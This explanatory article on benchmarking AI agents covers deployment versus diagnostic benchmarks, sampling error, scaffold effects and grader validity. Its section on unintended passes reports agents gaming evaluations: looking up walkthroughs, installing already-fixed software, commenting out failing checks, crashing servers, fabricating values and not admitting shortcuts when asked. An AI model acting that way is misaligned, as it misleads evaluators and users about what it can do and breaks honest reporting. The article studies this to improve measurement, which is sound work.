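# Deployment and diagnostic benchmarks for AI agents: what an end-to-end success rate does and does not show

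## Two questions a benchmark can answer about an agent

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare agents and track progress, and companies use them to decide whether to give an agent a piece of work.

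Agents are harder to test than models that answer single questions, because agents change things as they work and an early mistake may not cause a failure until many steps later. Evaluators therefore want to know whether an agent will do the job and, when it fails, why. They have started to use separate names for the two kinds of test, though usage has not settled. A deployment benchmark measures whether a complete agent finishes realistic tasks. A diagnostic benchmark uses controlled comparisons to find out why agents fail.

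### One task and its score

Suppose a company wants to add a second phone number to each customer record in its in-house software. Someone has to add a column to the database, make the storage code read and write it, extend the interface through which other programs fetch records, and put the new number on the web page. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain as its example of work in which each part depends on the one before.

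The company gives the whole job to a coding agent in one instruction. A run is one attempt, from the instruction to the moment the agent stops. Other writers call it a rollout, trajectory or trial; Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial". Because a model's output varies, evaluators usually want several runs of each task.

A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the run succeeded. For code, the grader is usually a set of tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real issues from Python projects, a run passes only if the agent's change makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The Anthropic guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from the state it leaves behind. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

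The end-to-end success rate is the share of runs that finish the whole task. If the agent attempts the phone-number change 100 times and all four parts work in 10 of them, the rate is 10%. Partial completion earns no credit, so a run that got everything right except the web page counts the same as a run that never opened a file.

The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the software around the model. It includes the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the rules for how much of its earlier work the model still sees and when to stop. A score measures the model and scaffold together, so quoting it as the model's score alone leaves out part of what was tested. Changing the scaffold can change the score substantially. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) had agents fix related bugs one after another in the same code, and varied only how the scaffold handled the growing transcript.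 GPT-5.5 fixed 49.0% of the bugs with the full transcript in view, 42.4% when the scaffold summarised the older part, and 35.2% when helper agents viewed and edited the files.

### The two definitions

In July 2026, Peng and colleagues at Tencent defined a deployment benchmark as a test of "whether the complete system succeeds under realistic budgets and interaction rules", and a diagnostic benchmark as a test of "which controlled contrast explains behavior that a simpler model of local competence does not".

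Local competence is how well an agent does on the parts of a job when it does each one separately. A simple model of local competence would be the guess that an agent fails the whole job only because there are more parts to get right. A diagnostic benchmark has to include a comparison whose result could count against that guess and in favour of a more specific explanation.

In the phone-number example, a deployment test gives the agent the whole job in the real code, with the tools, time limit and spending limit the company would set, and nobody steps in between the parts. The 10% success rate comes from this kind of test. A diagnostic test might give the same agent only the third part, the interface, and have it build once on its own storage code and once on storage code that an engineer has corrected. Suppose the agent completes the interface in 40% of runs on its own code and 80% on the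 corrected code. The difference would show that errors in the agent's storage code cause some of its failures on the interface, which the 10% can't show.

Deployment benchmarks prioritize realism, which Peng and colleagues call ecological validity. The test should resemble the conditions of actual use, including the awkward ones. Diagnostic benchmarks prioritize control. Evaluators must be able to save the program as it stood after the second part and start as many runs from there as they like. Coding suits this well because a repository snapshot restores the earlier state exactly, whereas a live website or a real customer can't be reset that way. Evaluators must also deliberately change one condition while keeping the rest fixed.

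A diagnostic comparison also depends on assumptions, which other people must be able to check. A saved state comes from a reference solution, and may not be compatible with the work of an agent that solved the second part in a different but valid way. An agent that starts at the third part may learn from its starting point where that part begins, which it would have had to work out when doing the whole task. Four separate starts may allow more time and more retries than one long run. Peng and colleagues want evaluators to declare such choices before they measure anything. Their proposed diagnostic measure, the horizon residual, compares success on the whole task with a prediction from separately tested parts, and its value depends on every one of these choices.

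These demands make a benchmark less realistic, since nobody at the company will restore a clean copy of the code between the second part and the third. Peng and colleagues conclude that neither kind of benchmark replaces the other. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents doing security work, makes the same division, pointing out that a final result doesn't show whether the agent ever reached the point where it could use the ability under study.

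### Four cases that are hard to sort

A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a deployment or a diagnostic benchmark. Two benchmarks from 2026 have "deploy" or "deployment" in their titles because the agent's task is to install software and get it running. In one of them, *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets a bare virtual machine, a research paper and the paper's code, and a hidden program then checks whether a chosen experiment from the paper runs. Five models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the 51 tasks. *DeployBench* is also a deployment benchmark in Peng and colleagues' sense, but because of how it scores runs. After each failure, a separate model inspects the machine and names a root cause. These causes rest on that one model's judgment and don't count toward the success rate, which comes from executed tests.

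Whether a benchmark is a deployment or a diagnostic benchmark depends on what evaluators hold fixed, what they vary and what they claim. The same tasks can serve either purpose, and four cases show how.

A benchmark of real software issues, scored pass or fail, is a deployment benchmark because it tests a whole agent on real work and gives a single verdict. In the usual protocol, as Jin and colleagues describe it, the agent starts from a clean copy of the project, receives one problem statement and edits the code, which must then pass tests that the benchmark's builders collected from that issue. Jin and colleagues object that the benchmark resets the project before every issue, whereas a maintainer works on code that earlier fixes have already changed. The result is therefore good evidence about single repairs but weaker evidence about months of upkeep. The same issues can also serve as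 a diagnostic benchmark if someone runs them twice with one difference, such as with and without a search tool, and measures its effect.

A benchmark can also start an agent from an oracle state, in which all the earlier work has already been done correctly. Jin and colleagues built 100 chains out of 304 issues from 54 Python projects. In the oracle condition, the agent works on each bug in code that already contains the official fixes for the earlier bugs. In the sequential condition, the code contains the agent's own earlier fixes instead. Across seven models and three scaffold settings, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the oracle condition and 36.5% in the sequential condition, and the sequential rate was lower in all 21 combinations. A third condition, which was sequential but also kept the conversation from one bug to the next, gave 36.9%, so keeping the conversation made almost no difference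 on average.

Taken alone, the oracle figure is another success rate, and a flattering one. Comparing it with the sequential figure is diagnostic because the bugs and the agent are the same while the earlier code differs. The comparison rules out the explanation that the bugs were simply too hard for the agents, but it does not distinguish between the ways inherited code can do harm. Jin and colleagues found that some agents had rewritten files the official fix never touched, and others had left out supporting changes that later fixes relied on.

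The way this study selected bug chains shows how the two purposes compete. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which a reference model could solve more than half of the bugs from the oracle state, so that failures would show the effect of inherited code and not just the difficulty of very hard bugs. This sharpens the comparison, but it leaves out much of the hardest work, so 36.5% does not estimate how often agents succeed on maintenance work in general.

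The third case is a realistic benchmark that reports the stage at which each run stopped. In *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), agents write or repair the configuration that turns an application into a running service. A grader rebuilds the service from the submitted files and checks whether it builds, becomes and stays ready, behaves correctly, and conforms to the specification. Seven models on the same scaffold each passed all four stages on 52.9% to 75.0% of 136 tasks. Of the 313 runs that failed, 52 stopped at the build stage, 110 at readiness, 97 at behaviour and 54 at conformance.

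This deployment benchmark also shows where a run failed, but not why. A service may fail to become ready because the agent misread the specification, never tried the service out, or ran out of steps. A step or time limit ended 103 of the 313 runs. Ding, Zhan and colleagues had predicted that readiness would be the most common point of failure, because it takes live interaction with a running system while configuration files are ordinary text. The counts match the prediction, but the explanation remains untested because nobody varied the amount of live interaction.

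The study also includes a comparison that resembles a diagnostic test, but its two conditions use different tasks, as the paper stresses. Agents resolved on average 82.0% of the tasks that start from a broken configuration and 51.3% of those that start with no configuration. The gap may come from the starting point or from the particular applications in each group. Testing agents on the same applications from both starting points would better separate these explanations.

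The last case, a synthetic memory test, seems the easiest to classify. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from travel-planning cases in which a newer wish has replaced a user's earlier one. Across versions of each case, the question, the correct memory and the expected answer stay the same, and only the other contents of the agent's memory change. The added entries may be neutral, unrelated, repetitions of the old history, or competitors for the same slot in the plan. Neutral and unrelated additions had little effect, while repetition and direct competition made agents much worse at adopting the newer wish. The test is diagnostic because its design could show whether the amount of stored material alone explained the failures.

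An artificial setting does not by itself make a benchmark diagnostic. According to *ActMem* (2026), well-known synthetic memory datasets mostly consist of questions and answers, and test whether a system can look something up more than whether it acts on what it remembers. A single accuracy figure from such a dataset does not show how well the system would do in realistic use or why it fails. Scores from an adjustable test can also be hard to interpret. In the synthetic part of *AMA-Bench* (2026), the builders lengthen an agent's history by enlarging the map or chaining more instructions together. This also makes the environment harder, so a falling score could reflect the longer history or the harder environment.

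### Two neighbouring distinctions

Evaluators also distinguish outcome scoring, which is based on the final state, from process scoring, which is based on the steps in the record of the run. Either kind can be used for deployment or diagnosis, though diagnosis has been one reason to adopt process scoring. *GroundEval* (2026) cites a line of benchmarks whose builders turned to intermediate steps because they could learn so little from the final success rate about how agents work.

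Process checks can be part of an ordinary pass mark. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle customer and business systems, a run passes only if the reply, the steps taken and the resulting records are all acceptable. For four systems, grading the reply alone would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. The stricter mark is more accurate, but it is still an end-to-end success rate. Conversely, Jin and colleagues check only whether tests pass, and get a diagnostic result by comparing conditions.

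A process score may also add less information than its name suggests. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,255 runs in which agents wrote a test for a known bug. Five judges scored how well each agent had worked. They were four language models, one of which was used both with and without reasoning before scoring. The study measured how much the scores improved predictions of whether the test was good, given the visible result and the cost of the run. Scores from the four smaller judges added no statistically detectable improvement. The largest judge's scores added 0.050 to the AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly drawn good test above a randomly drawn bad one. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read, could provide most of that gain. When the largest judge was told the visible result, the AUC of its scores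 alone rose by 0.103, so a supposed process score can substantially reflect the outcome. These results concern prediction, and a score that predicts failure well may still not identify its cause.

A second related distinction is between whole-system and component tests. A component test examines one part of an agent, for instance how often its memory returns the right entry. It doesn't establish whether that part is to blame when the whole agent fails, since an agent with a poor memory may fail because it runs out of time. Diagnostic tests often run the complete agent, as in the oracle comparison. Evaluators combine the two approaches when they swap one component inside an otherwise unchanged system. Jin and colleagues did so with their three ways of handling the transcript, and *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) describes a test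 kit with an adapter that lets evaluators exchange the memory store while keeping the surrounding framework.

### Earlier tests built to diagnose

Diagnostic benchmarks are older than language-model agents. The two examples here tested systems that are long out of date, but the benchmarks' designers faced the same problem and wrote about it clearly.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016; published 2017) concerns programs that answer questions about pictures. Existing test sets mixed several sources of error, so a wrong answer might come from poor recognition, poor reasoning or missing common sense. A program could also give a right answer without understanding the picture. For example, it could learn that people mostly ask what covers the ground when there is snow on it, and so answer "snow". The paper compares such programs to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed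 to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

To address this, they rendered 100,000 images of plain cubes, spheres and cylinders, which made recognition easy, and generated close to a million questions about them. Each question came with a small program listing the operations that lead to the answer, such as filtering by colour, then finding what is to the left, then counting. They balanced the answers so that guessing would not help, and checked this with models that had no access to the images. On questions about colour, which had eight possible answers, those models scored close to 12.5%, the rate expected by chance. Models that did have access to the images struggled when they had to store an attribute and compare it with another. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a later survey, credits the design with making diagnosis possible category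 by category.

Johnson and colleagues warned that accuracy on their test "is not an end goal in itself", because someone could write a program by hand that encoded all the rules of the test's artificial world but failed on real photographs. They wanted researchers to use the test alongside others.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) proposed "diagnostic experiments" for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The field already had small environments for single abilities, such as RiverSwim for exploration, and large ones, such as Atari games, that call on many abilities together. The new experiments were meant to work like a programmer's unit tests, each aimed at one ability, and had to be targeted, simple, challenging, scalable and fast.

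Osband and colleagues' memory experiment shows what they meant by scalable. The program sees one of two signals at the start of a corridor and has to repeat it at the end, and the experimenters lengthen the corridor from 1 step to 100. Two of their three learning programs had no working memory and learned nothing beyond a length of 1. The third did well up to about 30 steps and then dropped to guessing. A single average over all lengths would have hidden this sudden drop. Osband and colleagues could explain it because they knew that their training method passed information back through exactly 30 steps, which the curve alone could not have shown. The decisive check would have been to change the 30 and see whether the drop moved. Whether repeating one signal in a corridor measures what people ordinarily mean by memory is a separate question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures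 the ability it is supposed to measure.

### How common diagnostic measures are

The most recent count, in the October 2026 survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues), covers 64 benchmarks in a neighbouring area: 10 for agents that combine reasoning with physical action, 23 for agents that work through software, and 31 for robots. The survey classes 24 of them, including SWE-bench, as outcome-only because they report only the final result. Another 25 add measures such as progress, efficiency or cost without tying them to any particular ability. The remaining 15, a little under a quarter, include at least one measure that links performance to a specific ability.

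Chen and colleagues call these 15 process-diagnostic, but their standard is looser than that of Peng and colleagues. A benchmark qualifies if it sorts failures into categories that point to an ability, even if no controlled comparison supports those categories, so some of the 15 may not meet the stricter standard. Chen and colleagues also chose the 64 by hand and present comparisons between the three groups as descriptive.

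Of the 23 software-agent benchmarks they tallied, 16 require the agent to plan, and none scores planning separately. If an agent plans badly on any of those 16, the results show only a lower success rate.

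## What an end-to-end success rate supports

The strongest claim an end-to-end success rate supports is that a particular agent, on similar tasks and within the same budget, passes the same grader about that often. The rate can't show that the agent plans badly, but a company deciding whether to hand over a kind of work may need to know little more than how often it passes. People who quote success rates usually shorten the claim, for example to "the model can fix 60% of software bugs", and each qualifier they leave out adds a way for the shorter claim to be false.

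### Sampling error and repeated runs

An observed success rate carries sampling error when it is used to estimate how often an agent will succeed on future runs. If an agent passes 30 of 100 independent runs, its true rate could easily be 25% or 35%. The standard error, which measures how much the observed rate would vary across repeated sets of 100 runs, is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% interval of 21% to 39%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, runs from 22% to 40%.

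An interval this wide makes many comparisons inconclusive. If a second agent passes 40 of 100 runs, the 95% interval for the difference in success rate extends from about 3 points in favour of the first agent to 23 points in favour of the second. Halving the width takes four times as many runs. Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually narrows the interval too.

The calculation assumes independent runs, but benchmark runs often aren't independent. The 100 runs might be ten attempts at each of ten tasks. If the agent passes three of the tasks every time and fails the other seven every time, repeating the test on those ten tasks will give a result close to 30% again. But as an estimate of the success rate on similar tasks, the result is based on only ten observations, and the interval for three passes out of ten is about 11% to 60%. Narrowing that interval requires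 more tasks rather than more attempts at the same ten.

Repetition is also expensive. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, and for most combinations they could afford only one attempt per task. One of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified Mini, has 50 tasks, so each task counts for two percentage points. A score of 46% on it has a 95% interval of about 33% to 60%.

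Evaluators who repeat runs can report more than one figure. DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, has results from four full runs of each configuration. The research group Epoch AI charts the share of single attempts that pass, and also records pass@4 and a run-to-run interval. By the usual convention, pass@4 is the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in four attempts, a much easier standard than passing all four times.

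Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how consistently they pass each task. Suppose one agent has a 70% chance of passing any task on each independent attempt. In four attempts, it will pass at least once on about 99% of tasks and all four times on about 24%. A second agent always passes 70% of the tasks and always fails the rest, so both figures are 70%. The first agent suits a user who can recognise a bad result and try again, but it would be a poor choice for changing customers' bookings with nobody checking. Retrying doesn't help with the second agent, but a user who learns which tasks it can do can rely on it for those.

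### The whole system and its budget

"This agent" means the model and its scaffold together. Jin and colleagues moved GPT-5.5's score by about 14 points by changing how the scaffold handled the transcript, and other results show much larger effects.

Kapoor and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting on SWE-bench Verified Mini, each in two scaffolds. One was a general-purpose scaffold that they had built to work across benchmarks. The other was SWE-Agent, which gives a model a command interface designed for editing code repositories. Six of the twelve, all with models released by 2025, scored as follows:

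| Model and reasoning setting | General-purpose scaffold | SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42% | 54% |
| o4-mini, low | 6% | 54% |
| GPT-5, medium | 12% | 46% |
| o3, medium | 0% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6% | 0% |

With the general-purpose scaffold, Claude Opus 4.1 scores far higher than o4-mini at repairing software, but in SWE-Agent the two tie. Each score comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so small differences mean little. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between GPT-5's two scores, though, because their 95% intervals are about 6% to 24% and 33% to 60%.

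The specialised scaffold beat the general-purpose one for 11 of the 12 combinations here, but for only 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in published research. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on website tasks, Claude models did better with one browser scaffold and OpenAI's models with another, so even the ranking of the models depended on the scaffold. Readers can account for this only if evaluators disclose which scaffold they used.

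A model's name may not identify the exact model either. Kapoor and colleagues report that the hosting company Together AI began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day it came out. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosting companies, could by default serve the same model at different numerical precisions from one call to the next. Scaffolds can also change while keeping the same name. According to a note on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, its scaffold had a significant upgrade in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date may differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

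Some recorded failures come from the test environment. For example, if an agent hits a hosting company's rate limit and doesn't retry, the evaluation counts a wrong answer. On three of their benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had met a barrier, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% or more of failed tasks. The agents may have failed some of those tasks anyway. Such problems belong in a deployment result if they would also occur in real use, but they are a poor basis for a claim about the model.

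The budget covers time, steps and money, and its effect on the success rate varies by benchmark. In *FDE-Bench*, limits on steps or time ended about a third of the failed runs, so a larger budget might have produced a different rate. DeepSWE limits each run to 9,000 seconds, but according to Vaughan (2026) only 0.9% of runs reached that limit, so extra time could have changed the results very little.

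Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577. Their scores were two percentage points apart, so a buyer who saw only the scores would miss the difference in cost.

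### What the grader accepts

Concluding that an agent completed a task because it passed the grader requires trusting the grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two conditions for that trust. Outcome validity holds when a pass from the grader means that the agent did the task. Task validity holds when an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.

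Zhu and colleagues' best-known example concerns task validity in τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers under a company's rules. Some of the airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. They tested an agent that returns an empty response. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%. The do-nothing agent passes the impossible requests because the ticket should stay as it was, and it does so without looking anything up or reading any rules. A score of 45% on this test is therefore weak evidence of skill in customer service, and an evaluator can easily discover this by running a do-nothing agent alongside the real one.

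Other benchmarks fail on outcome validity. In KernelBench, agents write programs that run on graphics processors, and the benchmark compares their output with a correct program's on automatically generated inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that these inputs covered too few cases, so the benchmark overstated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without resolving any task. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity.

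Graders also reject correct solutions, and the two kinds of error don't simply cancel out. If a grader rejects a quarter of correct solutions and accepts a tenth of wrong ones, an agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks will score 62%, because the grader accepts 60 of its correct solutions and 2 of its wrong ones. An agent that solves 40% will score 36%, and one that solves 10% will score 16.5%. The grader makes strong agents look worse and weak agents look better, and it shrinks the real gap between the first two agents from 40 points to 26.

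Datacurve's audit of two coding benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and its own DeepSWE, suggests that errors of this size occur. SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, grades with tests taken from the original software projects. DeepSWE uses hand-written checks of the program's observable behaviour, so that any working solution can pass. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and asked a language model to judge whether each solution solved the problem.

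According to Vaughan, the inherited tests accepted wrong work at a rate of 8.5% and rejected correct work at a rate of 23.9%. For the hand-written checks, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. If these rates are shares of all the audited runs, the grader and the judge disagreed in 32.4% of runs with the inherited tests and 1.4% with the hand-written checks. The judge was a language model and could be wrong, and Datacurve had an interest in the result. Neither point is likely to explain so wide a gap, but the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

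OpenAI found similar faults in a benchmark it had cleaned up itself. In 2024, it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material problems in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

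In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task is to write a tool that reads type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the problem description didn't ask for. In one of these tasks, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

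The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That still matters a great deal for the highest scores. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and with about a sixth of the tasks known to be faulty, nobody could say how much of the remaining 19% reflected the limits of the models.

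OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A pipeline of software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and a separate review by engineers flagged 34.1%. Some of the tests were too strict and others too loose. The best models had by then reached a success rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

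Graders written by models also make errors. *VerifierBench (2026)* gave agents the information available for solving a task and had them write a program to check solutions. In all 36 configurations, these graders were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Graders produced by the system in *Veritas (2026)* showed the same tendency, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The benchmarks' official graders tended to accept wrong work instead. Because the direction of error varies between graders, there is no standard correction for a success rate.

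### Passes by an unintended route

An agent can also satisfy a sound grader in a way the evaluator never meant to allow. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, searched the center's own evaluation records for such cases. They sort the cases into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the scoring.

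On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, agents searched the internet for published walkthroughs. On SWE-bench Verified, some installed a newer version of the software that already contained the fix, and others commented out the checks that would have failed. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, where the task is to exploit a specific known vulnerability in a server, agents flooded the server with traffic until it crashed.

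Hamin and Edelman report that successful cheating of this kind accounted for at least 0.3% of the records on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, looking up the solution accounted for at least 0.1% and gaming the tests for at least 0.2%. Most of these figures are smaller than the sampling error of a typical benchmark, but 4.8% is not negligible. If agents succeeded in 20% of runs, it would be almost a quarter of their successes.

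Other evaluators have seen larger effects. NIST cites work by Scale AI, which found that blocking access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered a model's performance by about 15%. It also cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which an agent can pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute saw every model it tested attempt a forbidden shortcut, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. These attempts don't always produce a pass.

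Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search their run records for shortcuts and checked samples of its verdicts by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents came across the correct answer on Hugging Face or in a paper, though in some of these the agent noticed and carried on with the task. On CORE-Bench, one agent failed to run a research script, then edited the file to include made-up values. The search also found that the official τ-bench scaffold gave the model worked examples, some of which were tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard their runs with this scaffold, which had cost about $1,000.

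A model may have seen the answers in training, and the run record may then show nothing unusual. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified tasks over up to 15 turns each. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had gained this parameter around version 4.1.

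Such a pass fits the literal claim that the agent passed this grader, but it is poor evidence of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, because the agent relied on something that a new task won't have. Nobody has published the fix for a bug that a customer reported this morning, and a company's private code has no later version to install. Such passes can also distort comparisons because, as NIST points out, a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that doesn't.

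Whether a given route is unintended depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Programmers routinely look things up, and a company might be happy with an agent that finds an existing fix and installs it. A pass earned this way supports a claim that the agent can remove known bugs from a system, but not that it can repair bugs nobody has solved. NIST also holds that the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, and that whether the model understood it was breaking a rule is a separate question.

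### From the benchmark to real use

People easily forget that a success rate applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark, because benchmark names suggest a wider scope. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects. Epoch AI reports that experienced engineers estimated that 39% of its 500 tasks would take under 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. They estimated that only three would take more than four hours. Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark tests whether a model can make simple edits to a codebase. A time horizon, which is an estimate of how long a task an agent can manage, is also based on success rates and depends on the sample of tasks in the same way.

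Success on one benchmark may be a poor predictor of success on another in the same field. Kapoor and colleagues ranked their models on each benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. SWE-bench Verified Mini agreed fairly well with CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.77. Its agreement with USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, was 0.09, although both test coding. The average over all pairs was 0.46. These figures are rough because they come from only about a dozen model settings, but they don't support the idea that all coding benchmarks measure the same ability.

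Deployment also changes the standard for accepting an agent's work. In software, a change has to satisfy the project's maintainers as well as pass the tests. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code, and maintainers merge the ones they accept into main, the project's main version.

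METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers decided whether they would accept each change without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. To measure how strict and how variable the reviewers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of those.

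METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Reviewers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

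Several features of the study limit how widely its result applies. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they worked on old issues whose solutions they might have recognised. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers revise their changes after review. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the 24-point gap can't be assumed to hold for current agents. METR also found that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no real evidence of a trend.

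METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 failing changes covering 27 issues and found valid work on only one issue. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in most of the tasks it covered, but it checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected one. OpenAI had also selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to be concentrated.

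In real use, the result may also depend on how a person uses the agent. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) examines a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) that tested language models as medical assistants. Given complete descriptions of the cases in a single prompt, the models identified the right condition 95% of the time and the right course of action, such as self-care or hospital, 56% of the time. When people consulted the models in conversation, the figures were 34% and 44%, no better than for people without access to a model.

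Raman and colleagues broke the fall from 95% to 34% into steps. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with ones written by patients, still in a single message, lowered the models' accuracy to 83%. Letting the exchange run over several messages lowered it to 64%. They attribute the remaining 30 points to what happens after the model answers, because users, not the model, made the final decision in the trial. The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps, and Raman and colleagues don't expect the numbers to hold elsewhere.

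The 95% is for a model alone, and the 34% is for a model with a person using it. A better benchmark could have revealed the first two drops by including patients' messages and longer conversations. According to Raman and colleagues, no benchmark that scores only the model's answers would have revealed the last 30 points of the decline. Finding them took an experiment in which people made the decisions.

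The result can also depend on how success is measured. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which a language model helped health workers decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their orders and diagnoses after seeing the model's advice, and they preferred the notes they wrote with its help, but they did not get better at giving the tests to the patients who needed them.

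## Why a success rate does not identify the cause of failure

An agent that passes 41% of its runs fails the other 59%, and the people who built it will want to know what to repair. Reports of low scores often come with an explanation attached, for instance that agents lose track of long jobs. The score alone gives no reason to prefer that explanation to its rivals. The argument has three premises:

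1. A result supports one explanation over another only if the two predict different results.
2. If a run must pass every stage of a task, the success rate on the whole task is the product of the success rates at the stages.
3. Different causes of failure can lead to the same product.

So the whole-task rate, taken alone, can't choose between those causes.

The same rule about evidence applies in medicine, where a fever doesn't help a doctor choose between flu and malaria because both cause fevers. Statisticians measure how strongly a result favors one explanation over another with the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 favors neither. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) applies a stricter rule to benchmarks that claim to measure a capability. A benchmark fails if a system without the mechanism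 in question can pass, or if the benchmark can't single out a system that has it. The paper is about the mechanisms behind success, but the same reasoning applies to those behind failure.

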